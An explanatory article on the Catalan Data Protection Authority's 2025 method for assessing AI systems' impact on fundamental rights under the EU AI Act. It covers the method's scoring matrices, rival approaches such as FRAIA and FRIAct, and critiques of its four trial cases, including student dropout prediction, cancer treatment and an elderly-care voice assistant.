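# The Catalan Data Protection Authority's model for assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights

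## Origins of the model, up to January 2025

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) model is a method for judging how an AI system may harm people's fundamental rights and for choosing safeguards before the system is used. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some organisations to carry out such assessments. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) published the model in Barcelona on 28 January 2025. A working group under Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, wrote the method and tested it on four real projects in education, personnel management, cancer treatment and care for the elderly. Their guide, *Model FRIA* (Mantelero, Guzmán et al., 2025), contains the reasoning behind the method, a questionnaire, scoring tables and the four worked cases.

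### Rights, assessments and who owes them

A fundamental right in EU law is, for most purposes, a right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. The Charter protects old liberties such as freedom of expression and assembly, as well as personal data, non-discrimination, education and access to health care. A law may restrict most of these rights if the restriction is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact, so an assessor has to ask both whether there is an interference and whether it is justified. In an example from Mantelero and colleagues, the same AI video surveillance system may be proportionate in a district with a high crime rate and inappropriate elsewhere. "Human rights" is the corresponding term in international law, and the substance is largely the same.

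A FRIA is a structured check of how an AI system may harm people's rights and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation carries it out before using the system and repeats it when things change. The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a software firm that sells a diagnostic tool is a provider, and the hospital that uses it is a deployer. The duty to carry out a FRIA falls on deployers, and only for high-risk systems. The Act permits these systems but subjects them to its strictest duties. They include systems that Annex III lists for education, employment and public services.

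Even then, only some deployers must carry out a FRIA, as ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) notes. They are public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system but does not have to do one. At the launch, APDCAT described the duty more broadly, saying it applies whenever a project's use of AI may pose a high risk to people.

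The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) predates the AI Act. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. A DPIA is supposed to cover risks to people's rights in general, but Mantelero and colleagues observe that organisations often do that part badly. It also applies only to the processing of personal data, whereas the AI Act's protection of rights applies whether or not a system uses such data. Still, most AI systems that affect individuals do process personal data, which is a large part of why a data protection authority took up the subject.

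### The gap in the Act

The authors criticize the AI Act for requiring an assessment while giving little help with making one. They say the same of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, an international treaty on AI and human rights. According to APDCAT, the competent authorities at European level had issued no guidelines on the matter when the model came out.

An organisation left to itself could name a few rights and describe a few precautions without estimating how badly the system might affect anyone. Mantelero and colleagues think this would defeat the purpose of the assessment. Impact assessments in other fields, from the environment to cybersecurity, all estimate the size of the risk. Without an estimate, nobody can tell which safeguards would be adequate, and the organisation can't show afterwards that its safeguards worked, because it has no earlier level of risk for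 comparison. I think this last point matters most in a legal system where organisations are expected to demonstrate their compliance.

Templates for such assessments already existed. Mantelero had reviewed them in a 2024 article, which the guide relies on for its judgement that earlier proposals had methodological defects. Politecnico di Torino's *FRIA model* (2025), a notice from Mantelero's research centre, summarises the objections. Some templates cover many issues and give fundamental rights little attention, and some use methods that do not suit rights. Others had not been tested on concrete cases, or lacked detailed evidence of how they had performed.

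The guide gives a good example of why a method used in cybersecurity, where an assessor can give a whole system one overall risk level, does not suit rights. If an AI system has a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression, its overall impact is not medium, because good data protection does not compensate people who lose some of their freedom of expression. This argument against averaging is sound, even though it is part of a designer's criticism of rival designs.

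### The 2021 method and the talking doll

The 2024 article also set out the components of a template, much of which was older. Mantelero had proposed a combined human rights, social and ethical assessment in *AI and Big Data* (2018). The scoring method came from *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)* (Mantelero and Esposito, 2021). Mantelero and Esposito argued that the debate on AI had leaned too far towards ethics, and that expert committees were producing ethical guidelines without making clear which ethical framework they had adopted or why. They considered law, and human rights law in particular, a firmer base.

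To find out which rights were at stake in practice, they studied more than 700 decisions and documents from the data protection authorities of six countries. The authorities considered much more than privacy. For instance, they had warned that gathering identification data at a trade union rally might discourage people from attending, which concerns freedom of assembly.

Human rights impact assessments were already common for large industrial projects, but they were slow. One for the Bisha mine in Eritrea began in July 2013 and produced its final report in February 2014. Mantelero and Esposito wanted an assessment that the developer of a single AI product could manage. In their method, assessors rate four things for each right: the probability of harm, the share of people exposed to it, its gravity, and the effort needed to overcome it. Each rating is low, medium, high or very high, so a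 hesitant assessor has no midpoint to choose. The ratings rest on expert judgement because most of what matters here can't be measured.

The Catalan model took over the four variables, the four levels and the practice of combining them in tables, but the 2025 guide rules out averaging across all the rights. In 2021 the two authors had allowed such an average, though they called it "somewhat imprecise", and thought that future laws with a single risk scale might require one.

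The 2021 trials were exercises on paper. The main one concerned Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll that recorded children's speech and answered them. The toymaker Mattel had since withdrawn it after concerns about its security. Mantelero and Esposito imagined what the makers would have found if they had used the method. For privacy and data protection, they rated the probability of harm high and the exposure very high, since every child who used the doll was at risk. They also rated gravity high, because the users were young children who might confide sensitive things. They rated effort only medium, because parents could supervise the doll and have recordings erased.

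Their other case was a smart city plan in Canada, which they used to discuss how the effects of many AI systems combine in one place. They did not score it in full, as that would have taken extensive fieldwork and consultation. Both projects were over by then and they worked from documents, so they had not yet tested the method with an organisation that had a live project and something to lose from a bad score.

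### The authority and the working group

APDCAT supervises data protection in Catalonia's public sector. By the end of 2024, it had also been designated as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, according to DataGuidance's *APDCAT presents 2023 activity report and requests resizing to face AI challenges* (2024). APDCAT's director, Meritxell Borràs, then asked the Catalan Parliament for a firm commitment to resize the authority to match this role. Complaints had risen by 40%, according to the activity report for 2023.

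The same activity report mentions the launch of "DPD en xarxa", a network in which Catalonia's data protection officers learn from one another. These officers advise organisations on data protection law and monitor their compliance. The model came out of a working group in this network after about a year's work, according to Politecnico di Torino's *A new model for Artificial Intelligence design and development* (2025). Joana Marí, APDCAT's data protection officer and head of strategic projects, coordinated the project with Mantelero.

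Mantelero's four co-authors all came from organisations in Catalonia. Cristina Guzmán and Ruben Ortiz are the data protection officers of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and the University of Barcelona, respectively. Esther García heads the privacy office of CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, and M. Ascensión Moro heads the open government department of the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat, near Barcelona. The guide names sixteen participants in all, including staff from the Catalan government's research and universities department and from the agency that monitors university quality.

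The participants knew data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) from their daily work, and the model reflects that experience. Politecnico di Torino reports that people with the appropriate background can complete a first round with limited effort, and Mantelero and colleagues state that a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is not a task for laypeople. The list of participants includes no organisation of students, patients or employees.

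APDCAT owns the text, but under the guide's disclaimer, the opinions in it are the authors' responsibility and do not necessarily reflect the authority's official position. APDCAT, the authors and the group's members also decline liability for what anyone does or fails to do based on the guide. A public body that follows the method exactly therefore has no assurance from APDCAT that it has met its legal duties.

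### The presentation in Parliament

The authority presented the model in the Parliament of Catalonia on 28 January 2025, International Data Protection Day. Josep Rull, the Parliament's president, chaired the event with Borràs. Mantelero explained the method, and Marí moderated a panel on the cases with the four co-authors.

Borràs argued that data protection authorities play a very important part in supervising AI systems, and that the AI Act has strengthened it. She asked the Parliament and the Catalan government to define a legal framework for Catalonia that would reconcile competitiveness with protecting everyone's rights. The guide adds a legal argument for the authorities' role. If deployers neglect their FRIAs, or the bodies responsible for the AI Act fail to enforce them, data protection authorities could step in under Article 35 of the GDPR wherever a system processes personal data.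 The Catalan authority had an obvious interest in this view, having asked for more resources less than two months earlier, but the two laws do overlap.

### Was it the first?

APDCAT announced the model as the first FRIA methodology for AI "applied to specific cases in Europe". Mantelero and colleagues make a narrower claim, that their initiative is the first based both on applying a FRIA methodology to real cases and on actively working with public and private bodies that use AI.

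The model's obvious rival is the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations in 2021. The ministry's English edition, *Impact Assessment* (2022), describes it as a discussion and decision-making tool for government organisations. A team of lawyers, technical staff, managers and others works through four parts: why the organisation wants the algorithm, what goes into it, how the organisation will use the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake.

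Dutch officials had used the FRAIA on a real AI system well before the Catalan project began. From May 2022 to January 2023, the province of Fryslân took part in an assessment of its deep learning system for mapping heathland from satellite images, which helps the province monitor nature reserves. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team combined the FRAIA with Z-Inspection, a procedure for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. The report names the system and discusses the rights one by one, from a healthy living environment to good administration.

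A larger trial followed, with fifteen pilots at bodies that included the tax administration, the education inspectorate and the city of The Hague. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on the pilots, one of which was unfinished at the time of writing. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the pilots took place between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. The report came out in June 2024, seven months before the event in Barcelona.

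APDCAT's version of the claim is therefore wrong, unless "FRIA" means only an assessment designed around the AI Act. The paper's version is easier to defend, because the Dutch pilots took place almost entirely in the public sector. The two sets of trials also differ in what readers can learn from them. Straatman and colleagues anonymised the feedback from their pilots, so readers cannot follow a single assessment from the system's description to the verdict on a right. Several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question adequately, and some wanted outside help judging how severely an algorithm affected a right. The report also left open whether a FRAIA would satisfy the AI Act.

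Mantelero was more careful than the authority when he told Politecnico di Torino in February 2025 that some earlier methods had shortcomings and that others lacked either concrete trials or detailed evidence of their performance. The fifteen anonymous pilots fit that description. The Fryslân report fits it less well, although a system that maps heathland raises far less serious questions about rights than one that helps to manage employees or treat cancer.

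## The method published in January 2025

The model has three phases. In planning and scoping, the organisation describes the system and lists the rights it might affect. In risk analysis, assessors rate the impact on each of those rights. In risk management, they choose safeguards, rate the impact on each right again assuming the safeguards are in place, and monitor the system in use. The sequence follows ordinary risk management, as in the international standard ISO 31000. Mantelero and colleagues wanted the assessment to fit with those that organisations already make for data protection and security. Each assessment covers one application in one setting, not a technology in general.

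### Planning and scoping

The first phase follows a questionnaire of twenty questions. Section A covers the system's aims and main features, the countries where it is used, its data, the people it is likely to affect, and those responsible for designing and running it. Section B covers the rights at stake and the laws, courts and decisions that bear on them. In section C, the organisation lists the controls it already has, such as a DPIA. Section D, the longest, covers stakeholders and due diligence. Its questions include which groups to involve, whether the provider has checked its suppliers, whether anyone has told the public about the possible impact, and whether managers and procurement staff have had training on rights.

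The answers should reveal risks that come from the system's design, other equipment, and the context of use. For instance, a system that assesses eligibility for benefits may discriminate against groups underrepresented in its training data. A tool that reads medical scans may miss cancers because the scanner produces poor images, even if the tool itself works well. Nobody rates anything at this stage. If the system clearly can't harm the people concerned, the assessment ends here.

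Mantelero and colleagues reject a long checklist because the uses of AI, the settings and the groups affected vary too much for any list to cover. They treat the twenty questions as a starting point and expect assessors to add their own. According to Politecnico di Torino, the trials showed that organisations can do without a long list and concentrate on the core elements of the impact. ECNL worries that organisations will be tempted to reduce the exercise to a checklist and lose the structured discussion of harm it is meant to produce.

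The twenty questions do not cover whether the organisation needs an AI system. The method mentions an analysis of needs at the start of this phase, but the Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) wants every assessment to begin by asking whether the system is necessary and proportionate, to consider non-automated alternatives, and to require evidence for any claimed gain in efficiency. An organisation that follows only the Catalan questionnaire could carefully rate the impact on every right without considering whether extra staff would do the job as well.

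### The four ratings

In the second phase, assessors describe the possible impact on each right and then estimate its likelihood and severity, the two components of risk in the AI Act's own definition. Likelihood combines probability and exposure. Severity combines gravity and effort. The guide defines the levels as follows:

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
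| Low | Harm is improbable or highly improbable | Few or very few of the identified population | Minor harm to the exercise of the right | People can overcome the harm without any problem (time spent correcting information, irritation) |
| Medium | Harm may occur | Some of the population | Significant harm | They can overcome it despite a few difficulties (extra costs, fear, stress, minor ailments) |
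| High | There is a high probability of harm | The majority | Serious harm | They can overcome it, but with serious difficulties (economic loss, damage to property, worsening health) |
| Very high | Harm is highly probable | Almost the whole population | Serious or even irreversible harm | They cannot overcome it (long-term illness, death) |

Assessors measure exposure relative to the people the system might affect, so a tool that a single school uses on all its pupils can have very high exposure. They rate probability from earlier cases and comparable situations, or from scenarios and simulations. Gravity depends more on legal analysis. The usual criteria are the intensity, consequences and duration of the interference, and assessors also consider whether the people affected are vulnerable or dependent on others.

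Some of these definitions are very similar. An assessor would probably struggle to distinguish "a high probability" from "highly probable", especially without percentages. The definition of the top level of gravity also refers to irreversible harm, which effort is supposed to measure.

### From four ratings to one

Three matrices combine the ratings. Each is a grid of four rows and four columns, and the colour of a cell gives the result. The first turns probability and exposure into likelihood, and the second turns gravity and effort into severity. In the four worked cases these two matrices give the same results, and it makes no difference which variable in a pair has the higher rating:

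| Pair of ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Very high and high | Very high |
| Very high and medium | High |
| Very high and low | Medium |
| High and medium | Medium |
| High and low | Medium |
| Medium and medium | Medium |
| Medium and low | Low |
| Low and low | Low |

No case pairs two high ratings or two very high ones. Only the case on care for the elderly departs from the pattern, because its low probability and very high exposure give low likelihood instead of medium.

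The third matrix combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on the fundamental right. For example, when likelihood is very high, low severity gives medium impact and high severity gives very high impact.

Risk assessors use grids of many sizes, from three by three to six by four. Mantelero and colleagues prefer four by four partly because it has no midpoint. They also wanted to give more weight to the high and very high levels, in keeping with the AI Act's focus on high risk, and saw little use in dividing the lower end of the scale more finely. Medium results are still common. Four pairs in the table above give a medium result, and eight of the fifteen rights scored in the four cases had a medium overall impact.

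### An example: the right to health

One case involves a system that analyses medical images to predict how cancer patients will respond to a treatment. If it works badly, a patient may receive treatment that is ineffective and harmful. The developers planned to train it on data from European patients and then test it elsewhere, so the assessors rated the probability of harm as medium for European patients and high for others. They rated exposure as very high because an error could affect anyone whose images the system analyses. Likelihood was therefore high for European patients and very high for others.

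Gravity was very high for everyone. Effort depended on the type of cancer. Where later check-ups can correct the system's error, the assessors rated it medium, which makes severity high. Where they can't, effort was high and severity very high. This leaves four scenarios for a single right:

| Patients | Can follow-up correct an error? | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact | Residual impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
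| European | Yes | High | High | High | Medium |
| European | No | High | Very high | Very high | High |
| Other | Yes | Very high | High | Very high | High |
| Other | No | Very high | Very high | Very high | High |

The last column comes from the third phase. The assessors proposed telling health professionals about the tool's limits and the kinds of error it makes, distinguishing fast-progressing cancers from others, and reminding staff to allow for the imaging equipment's error rate. They assumed these measures would lower both probability and effort by one level. Exposure and gravity stayed very high.

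Letting assessors split a right in this way is useful, since one rating for all patients would have hidden the only group with a lower impact. The second scoring is less convincing. Two of the three measures are notices to staff, and the assessors cite no evidence that such notices reduce the probability of harm by a full level. Their rating of effort as high is also questionable. Very high effort is defined as harm that people cannot overcome, which seems to fit better if follow-up can't correct an error in cancer treatment. If effort had started at very high and dropped one level, the patients in the bottom row would have had a very high residual impact.

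### Safeguards and repetition

In the third phase, the organisation identifies safeguards, puts them into practice and monitors how the system works. It records the assessment in two tables. The first lists the likelihood, severity and overall impact for each right beside the planned safeguards, and the second rates them again as if the safeguards were in place. The team in the university case said this second rating was one of the most demanding parts of the work, because it is hard to imagine how untried measures will affect a right.

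Mantelero and colleagues describe the assessment as a design tool rather than a final check on a finished product. Developers can score a design, change it and score it again until the residual impact is acceptable. The common scale lets them compare versions. For example, a bank that changes its credit-scoring algorithm can see whether the impact on non-discrimination has gone up or down.

The cycle starts again after release if the technology, society or the setting changes. Such a change can alter the ratings for rights the assessors have already considered, or require them to consider others. Simón Castellano, in *L'avaluació d'impacte en els drets fonamentals de l'ús d'intel·ligència artificial* (2025), argues for the same practice on legal grounds. The AI Act refers to updating the information in an assessment, but new facts about a system's purpose or setting can change the level of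 risk considerably, so an organisation that only updated the description would be complying for appearance's sake.

The model doesn't set a level at which residual impact becomes acceptable. An organisation with a high residual impact, as in three of the four cancer scenarios, has to decide for itself whether to go ahead, redesign the system or abandon it.

### Each right on its own

The scoring ends with one overall impact for each right. Assessors may compare these results to decide which right needs safeguards first, but they never average them, since a low impact on one right doesn't make up for a high impact on another.

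Rights sometimes conflict, and the law may then allow one interest to prevail. In the Catalan model, assessors balance the interests only after they have scored the impact on each right. Balancing compares the importance of two interests and does not change the size of the harm. In the university case, which concerns a platform that predicts which students may drop out, the assessors accepted some impact on privacy and data protection because of the benefits for education. The impact on privacy remains medium in their table. If they had balanced first, the expected benefit would have lowered the rating, leaving them less reason to look for safeguards.

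Assessors consider legal obligations at the same late stage. If the law requires a feature that affects a right, they must treat the resulting risk as acceptable to the extent that the system meets the legal requirement.

The method bans offsetting between rights, but within a single right one variable can still offset another. The assessors rated the university platform's likelihood of affecting students' privacy as very high, because it would constantly monitor their academic performance and all of them would be exposed. They rated the impact as medium because they thought the harm minor and easy to overcome. That seems defensible here, but offsetting within a right means that "medium" can describe either a small harm to everyone or a moderate harm that may or may not happen.

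### What the ratings can hide

Critics of risk matrices have long pointed to this loss of information. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people may also rate the same risk differently, because they have to interpret the categories. The Catalan model is especially vulnerable to these problems because its third matrix uses results that the first two have already simplified.

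Exposure is especially hard to rate for rights that protect minorities. The university's assessors thought it highly probable that the platform would misjudge students whose circumstances were missing from the data. They rated exposure low because there were few such students, which made likelihood medium. The cancer team considered discrimination against ethnic groups whose medical images may differ from those in the training data. The team counted only members of those groups as the population, which made exposure very high. Combined with the same high probability, this made likelihood very high. The definition of exposure permits either choice of population, and in these cases the choice changed likelihood by two levels.

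Results from the third matrix also differ between the cases. In the university and personnel cases, high likelihood with medium severity gives medium impact, and a medium rating paired with a low one gives low impact. In the cancer and elderly care cases, the same pairs give high and medium impact, respectively. Yet Mantelero and colleagues state that the matrices were the same in all four cases. These ratings come from the guide's Croatian edition, but translation errors are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. It looks as if two teams used one version of the matrix and the other two used another. Under the stricter version, the impact on all three rights in the personnel case would have been medium instead of low.

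The document acknowledges that the ratings rest on judgement, and addresses this through the choice of who judges and on what basis. In each trial, an expert within the organisation, usually the data protection officer, made a first analysis and discussed it with a specialist in these assessments. Experts from all the participating organisations then debated the case, and the organisation's own experts made a final review. Case law should guide the severity ratings, and knowledge of the setting should guide the likelihood ratings. The document adds that involving the people concerned can help.

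Having a group of experienced people give reasons for their ratings is a good answer to the charge that the ratings are arbitrary. The group will probably catch an eccentric rating, and others can dispute the recorded reasons. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the ratings are inconsistent. Two of the four teams wrote "not applicable" where the questionnaire has a field for the most relevant decisions on the rights at stake, so case law is unlikely to have guided them much. The group debates also left the discrepancy in the third matrix unresolved. In the published cases, no two teams scored the same system separately, which would have been the obvious way to find out how much the result depends on the assessors.

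### A numerical alternative

Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues propose a more numerical method, called FRIAct, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (2025). They cite the Catalan guide as a recent example of work on the problem. Both methods give each right its own final result, but they reach it quite differently.

FRIAct also begins with the system's purpose and context. Assessors then answer a questionnaire about the system, and each answer carries a risk level from 1 to 10. They average these levels within each section, then average the section results to get one indicator for the system. Some answers are "blockers", which can override a section's average and compromise the whole assessment. Assessors separately score the probability and severity of the impact on each right, and combine the result with the questionnaire indicator to get the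 final FRIAct score for that right. Cosentini and colleagues demonstrate the method on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that combines conventional machine learning with generative AI.

A ten-point scale can show improvements too small to change the rating on the Catalan model's four-level scale. When the team in the elderly care case re-scored the right to data protection, it had to write that gravity was still medium but lower than before. With FRIAct, the team could have recorded a lower number, which would help a developer compare two similar designs.

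However, the numbers in FRIAct also begin as judgements. Someone has to decide that an answer deserves a 7, and averaging the scores makes sense only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Cosentini and colleagues call the part of their method that scores the rights "semi-quantitative" and use levels such as low, medium and high where numbers aren't feasible. The blockers are a sensible precaution, because without them many harmless answers could hide one very serious problem.

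The questionnaire's average describes the system as a whole but is part of the score for every right, so good answers about one aspect of the system can lower the score for a right that has little to do with that aspect. This brings back part of what Mantelero and colleagues wanted to exclude. In the Catalan model, the questionnaire produces no score, and its answers affect a right's rating only if the assessors find them relevant to that right.

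## The four trial cases and their results

### How the trials ran

Each of the four published cases went through four rounds of review. Mantelero and colleagues report that people with suitable experience can finish a first assessment, including the safeguards and the second scoring, in two or three meetings of three hours each. They conclude that a FRIA does not put an excessive burden on organisations.

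The Dutch FRAIA pilots took a similar amount of time, about five hours each, as Russo Botero and Scott note in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a report for CECU. They add that the Catalan estimate leaves out later rounds of assessment and the work of changing the system. The Catalan participants had also spent about a year in the working group, so newcomers would probably need longer.

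The cases appear as the participants wrote them, not as examples of best practice, and some are much more detailed than others. The working group withheld other cases because they were confidential, including some in which the assessment had influenced the system's design. Russo Botero and Scott would have liked a banking case, because the duty to carry out a FRIA covers credit scoring and the sector discloses few assessments. More cases were still under evaluation in January 2025, and the working group planned to publish them later. In mid-2025, APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) still listed four cases.

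The trials are good evidence that organisations with experienced data protection staff can use the method, and that it can lead them to change a system. They are not evidence that the ratings are accurate, because no team compared its ratings with what later happened to the people concerned. They also cannot show whether different assessors would agree, because only one team scored each project. The residual scores are forecasts, so a lower score does not mean that harm has been prevented.

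### Predicting which students will drop out

The university platform would identify students at risk of dropping out so that tutors could help them early. It would combine records from previous years with each student's school results, enrolment data, marks and personal circumstances, such as a job or a grant. It would group students before they started their courses and update the groups as they progressed.

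The designers proposed dashboards that marked each student green, yellow or red. Green meant a chance of more than 80% of staying, and red meant a chance of more than 50% of leaving. Yellow covered 20% to 60%, so the published bands overlap.

During the assessment, the team changed who would see this information. Only tutors would have full access. Teachers would see combined figures for their classes, to avoid unconsciously stigmatising a few weak students. Students would have no dashboard, because the team feared that seeing a colour would cause them stress or anxiety. The team also decided not to use health data about disabilities and special educational needs. It noticed that the algorithm had no data on events such as the death of a close relative, and recommended looking at each student's risk individually.

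The scores before and after the safeguards were as follows:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Medium, unchanged | Medium to low | Medium to low |
| Privacy and family life | Very high to high | Low, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |
| Data protection | High to medium | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |
| Non-discrimination | High to medium | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |

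Only dignity ended with a lower overall impact. For the other three rights, likelihood fell by one level but the overall impact did not change. This pattern depends on the inconsistency in the third matrix. Under the stricter version, the same safeguards would have lowered the impact on data protection and non-discrimination from high to medium, while the impact on dignity would have stayed at medium.

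The team also concluded that the platform did not affect the right to education, because it did not restrict access to education. Meritxell Borràs, APDCAT's director, gave a different account in ARA's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights* (November 2025). She said the colours had discouraged both teachers and students, "and the right to education was affected". ARA presents this as something that happened in practice, but in the guide, stigma and anxiety are side effects that the team wanted to avoid, and the case describes no trial with students.

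Borràs's view of the right to education is more convincing. A student discouraged by a red mark still has a university place but may get less out of it. The team counted the benefits for education when it accepted the platform's impact on privacy, so it should have scored the possible harm to education too.

### Choosing staff for vacancies

The personnel case concerns an unnamed company whose system uses four machine learning models to estimate how well each employee would suit a vacancy. The models use the employee's grade, duties, productivity and other work data, as well as the size and type of the workplace with the vacancy. Human resources staff see a ranking that can include people who have not applied, and they make the decision themselves.

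The team scored data protection, non-discrimination (together with gender equality), and workers' right to information and consultation, and found a low overall impact on all three. It rated the probability of harm as low each time, mostly because of controls the company already had. The company had carried out a DPIA, checked the system for bias, and set up procedures for informing employees. Its internal rules for developing AI also included 144 controls from a guide by the Spanish data protection agency.

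The team gave its highest severity rating, "high", to the effort needed to overcome discrimination, because the company might discover a wrong result only after filling the post. It proposed one new safeguard, training human resources staff not to rely too heavily on the system. It did not score the rights again.

Counting existing controls makes sense if the company only wants to know what remains to be done. But without a score for the system before those controls, nobody can tell how much they achieve or how serious the impact would be if one failed. The team states that the system is not biased, for instance, but describes no test and gives no figures. Counting existing controls also makes the case hard to compare with the others, since a low score may reflect a harmless system or a dangerous one with good controls.

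### Predicting the response to cancer treatment

The cancer system would predict a patient's response to treatment, the side effects, and the outlook for the next five years. Doctors could use the predictions to avoid treating patients more than necessary. The developers planned to train the system on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and then test it outside Europe. The guide gives two different figures for the number of centres in these tests, eight and three.

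The risk of discrimination scored very high for both likelihood and severity. Medical images may differ between ethnic groups, so the system might be less accurate for some patients outside Europe, who would then receive worse treatment. The team proposed widening the training data so that no relevant group would be underrepresented. Assuming this would work, the team lowered its ratings for both the probability of harm and the effort needed to overcome it from high to low. The overall impact fell from very high to medium, the only drop of two levels in the four cases.

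The team was wrong to lower the effort rating, because it rated the work of adapting or retraining the algorithm instead of the difficulty for patients. A better algorithm doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment. If effort had stayed high, severity would have stayed very high, and with medium likelihood the residual impact would have been high, judging by how the elderly care team combined the same two ratings.

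The team also treated the wider dataset as a safeguard only against discrimination. When it re-scored the right to health for patients outside Europe, it lowered the probability of harm only from high to medium. Discrimination and harm to health both come largely from the same gap in the data, so a dataset that fixed one should help with the other. The team seems to have missed this connection because it scored each right separately.

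The overall impact on data protection was medium both before and after the safeguards. The team rated the probability of harm as low because the project was subject to ethical review and a DPIA. According to the questionnaire, however, the DPIA still had to be done, so the low rating relied partly on an assessment that did not yet exist.

Borràs told ARA that the system had relied only on data from white patients, and that the study was extended to other continents as a result. The guide gives the patients' countries but not their ethnicity, and it includes the tests outside Europe in its description of the project. The assessment's contribution was the proposal to widen the training data.

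The team acknowledged that data protection officers know the law on personal data and privacy, but may not know enough about other rights even to identify which ones a system affects. It also said that comparing rights across continents would take more legal research than most organisations have the resources to do. The team asked for guidance on the minimum content of each right, either worldwide or by region or legal tradition.

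### A voice assistant for older people

ATENEA is a voice-controlled tablet, without buttons or a touchscreen, for people over 65 who live alone. They can use it to call relatives or the emergency services, book appointments with a doctor or social services, and get reminders about medicines. The project was in a pilot phase, with funding from the Catalan government under the EU's recovery plan.

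The tablet always listens for the words "Hello ATENEA". Anything it picks up before then stays on the device. Once the user says the words, the system processes the conversation in the cloud and stores it to train the algorithm. Calls and other conversations with a particular service remain private. The team was particularly concerned that someone might unlawfully process sensitive data or use the recordings to build profiles of users.

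| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | High to low | Medium, unchanged | High to medium |
| Non-discrimination | Medium to low | Very high to medium | High to medium |
| Health care | Low, unchanged | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |
| Social assistance | Low, unchanged | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |
| Access to services of general economic interest | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |

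To protect personal data, the team proposed a ban on profiling, human oversight by trained staff, and voice identification only for users who choose it. For health care and social assistance, where a fault could stop someone from getting help, it proposed better technical support and information about other ways to reach the services. The last right in the table covers people who can't get ATENEA because public bodies lack the money to provide it. Its score depends on government funding, so it did not change.

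The non-discrimination result is the most troubling of the four cases. The assistant may not understand people with speech impairments or those who speak Catalan or Spanish poorly, and the team warned that this could exclude them. The team proposed training the assistant to handle some of these difficulties, but also restricting who could use it. In the second scoring, exposure fell from medium to low partly because of limits related to language skills. People outside those limits do not get a service meant to reduce isolation, so a measure that improved the discrimination score also causes the exclusion the team had warned about.

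Some of the second scoring also contradicts the first. For social assistance, the team wrote that gravity had fallen from very high to high and effort from medium to low. It had originally rated gravity as high and effort as low, so neither had changed.

### Which population counts as exposed

Three of the four teams rescored the rights they had assessed, twelve in all. The overall impact fell for five rights and stayed at medium for the other seven. How comparable such results are depends partly on whom the assessors count as exposed.

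For dignity, the university team compared the few students at risk with all students, while the cancer team counted only the ethnic groups at risk. The university team was also inconsistent within its own case. For non-discrimination, it rated exposure as very high because the algorithm would apply to every student.

The ATENEA team rated exposure to discrimination as medium because a limited number of people would have speech or language problems. If it had counted only those people, as the cancer team did with ethnic groups, exposure and likelihood would both have been very high, and the overall impact on non-discrimination would have risen from high to very high.

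If assessors measure exposure against all users, a harm confined to a small minority gets a low rating even if it is certain to affect every member of that minority. Counting only the group at risk therefore suits non-discrimination better. But an assessor who defines the group narrowly enough will always find that nearly all of it is exposed, which makes the rating nearly uninformative. Assessors should at least state which population they are using and keep to it when they compare designs.

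People can also belong to more than one small group. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that assessors should draw on intersectionality, which considers how different kinds of disadvantage combine. None of the Catalan teams scored such a combination. An older person with both a speech impairment and limited Spanish, for example, may have much more trouble with ATENEA than someone with only one of these difficulties.

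### Whether affected people had a say

Older people and their professional and family carers helped design ATENEA, and users helped develop its features from the start. The case description does not mention any of them taking part in the scoring, or any consultation with people the limits on use would exclude.

The other three cases describe less participation. The company informed its employees and their representatives about the system's purpose, logic and consequences. But besides the people affected, the only stakeholders it said should be involved were its own evaluation teams and legal department. The university team named families and teachers, and the cancer team named patients' associations, but neither team describes contacting them.

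This falls well short of CECU's (2025) recommendation to involve affected people from the start and give them real influence over decisions. Russo Botero and Scott explain that organisations would have to address people's concerns, justify their decisions and be willing to stop a deployment. They note that the Catalan questionnaire prompts organisations to identify who should take part, but that the guide offers no specific advice on public participation.

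ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, wrote its December 2025 guide mainly for public authorities, together with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The two organisations want an assessment to inform the decision whether to deploy a system, not merely to justify it afterwards. According to Russo Botero and Scott, an earlier draft led by ECNL required a multidisciplinary group to deliberate and to justify its choice of risk levels in writing.

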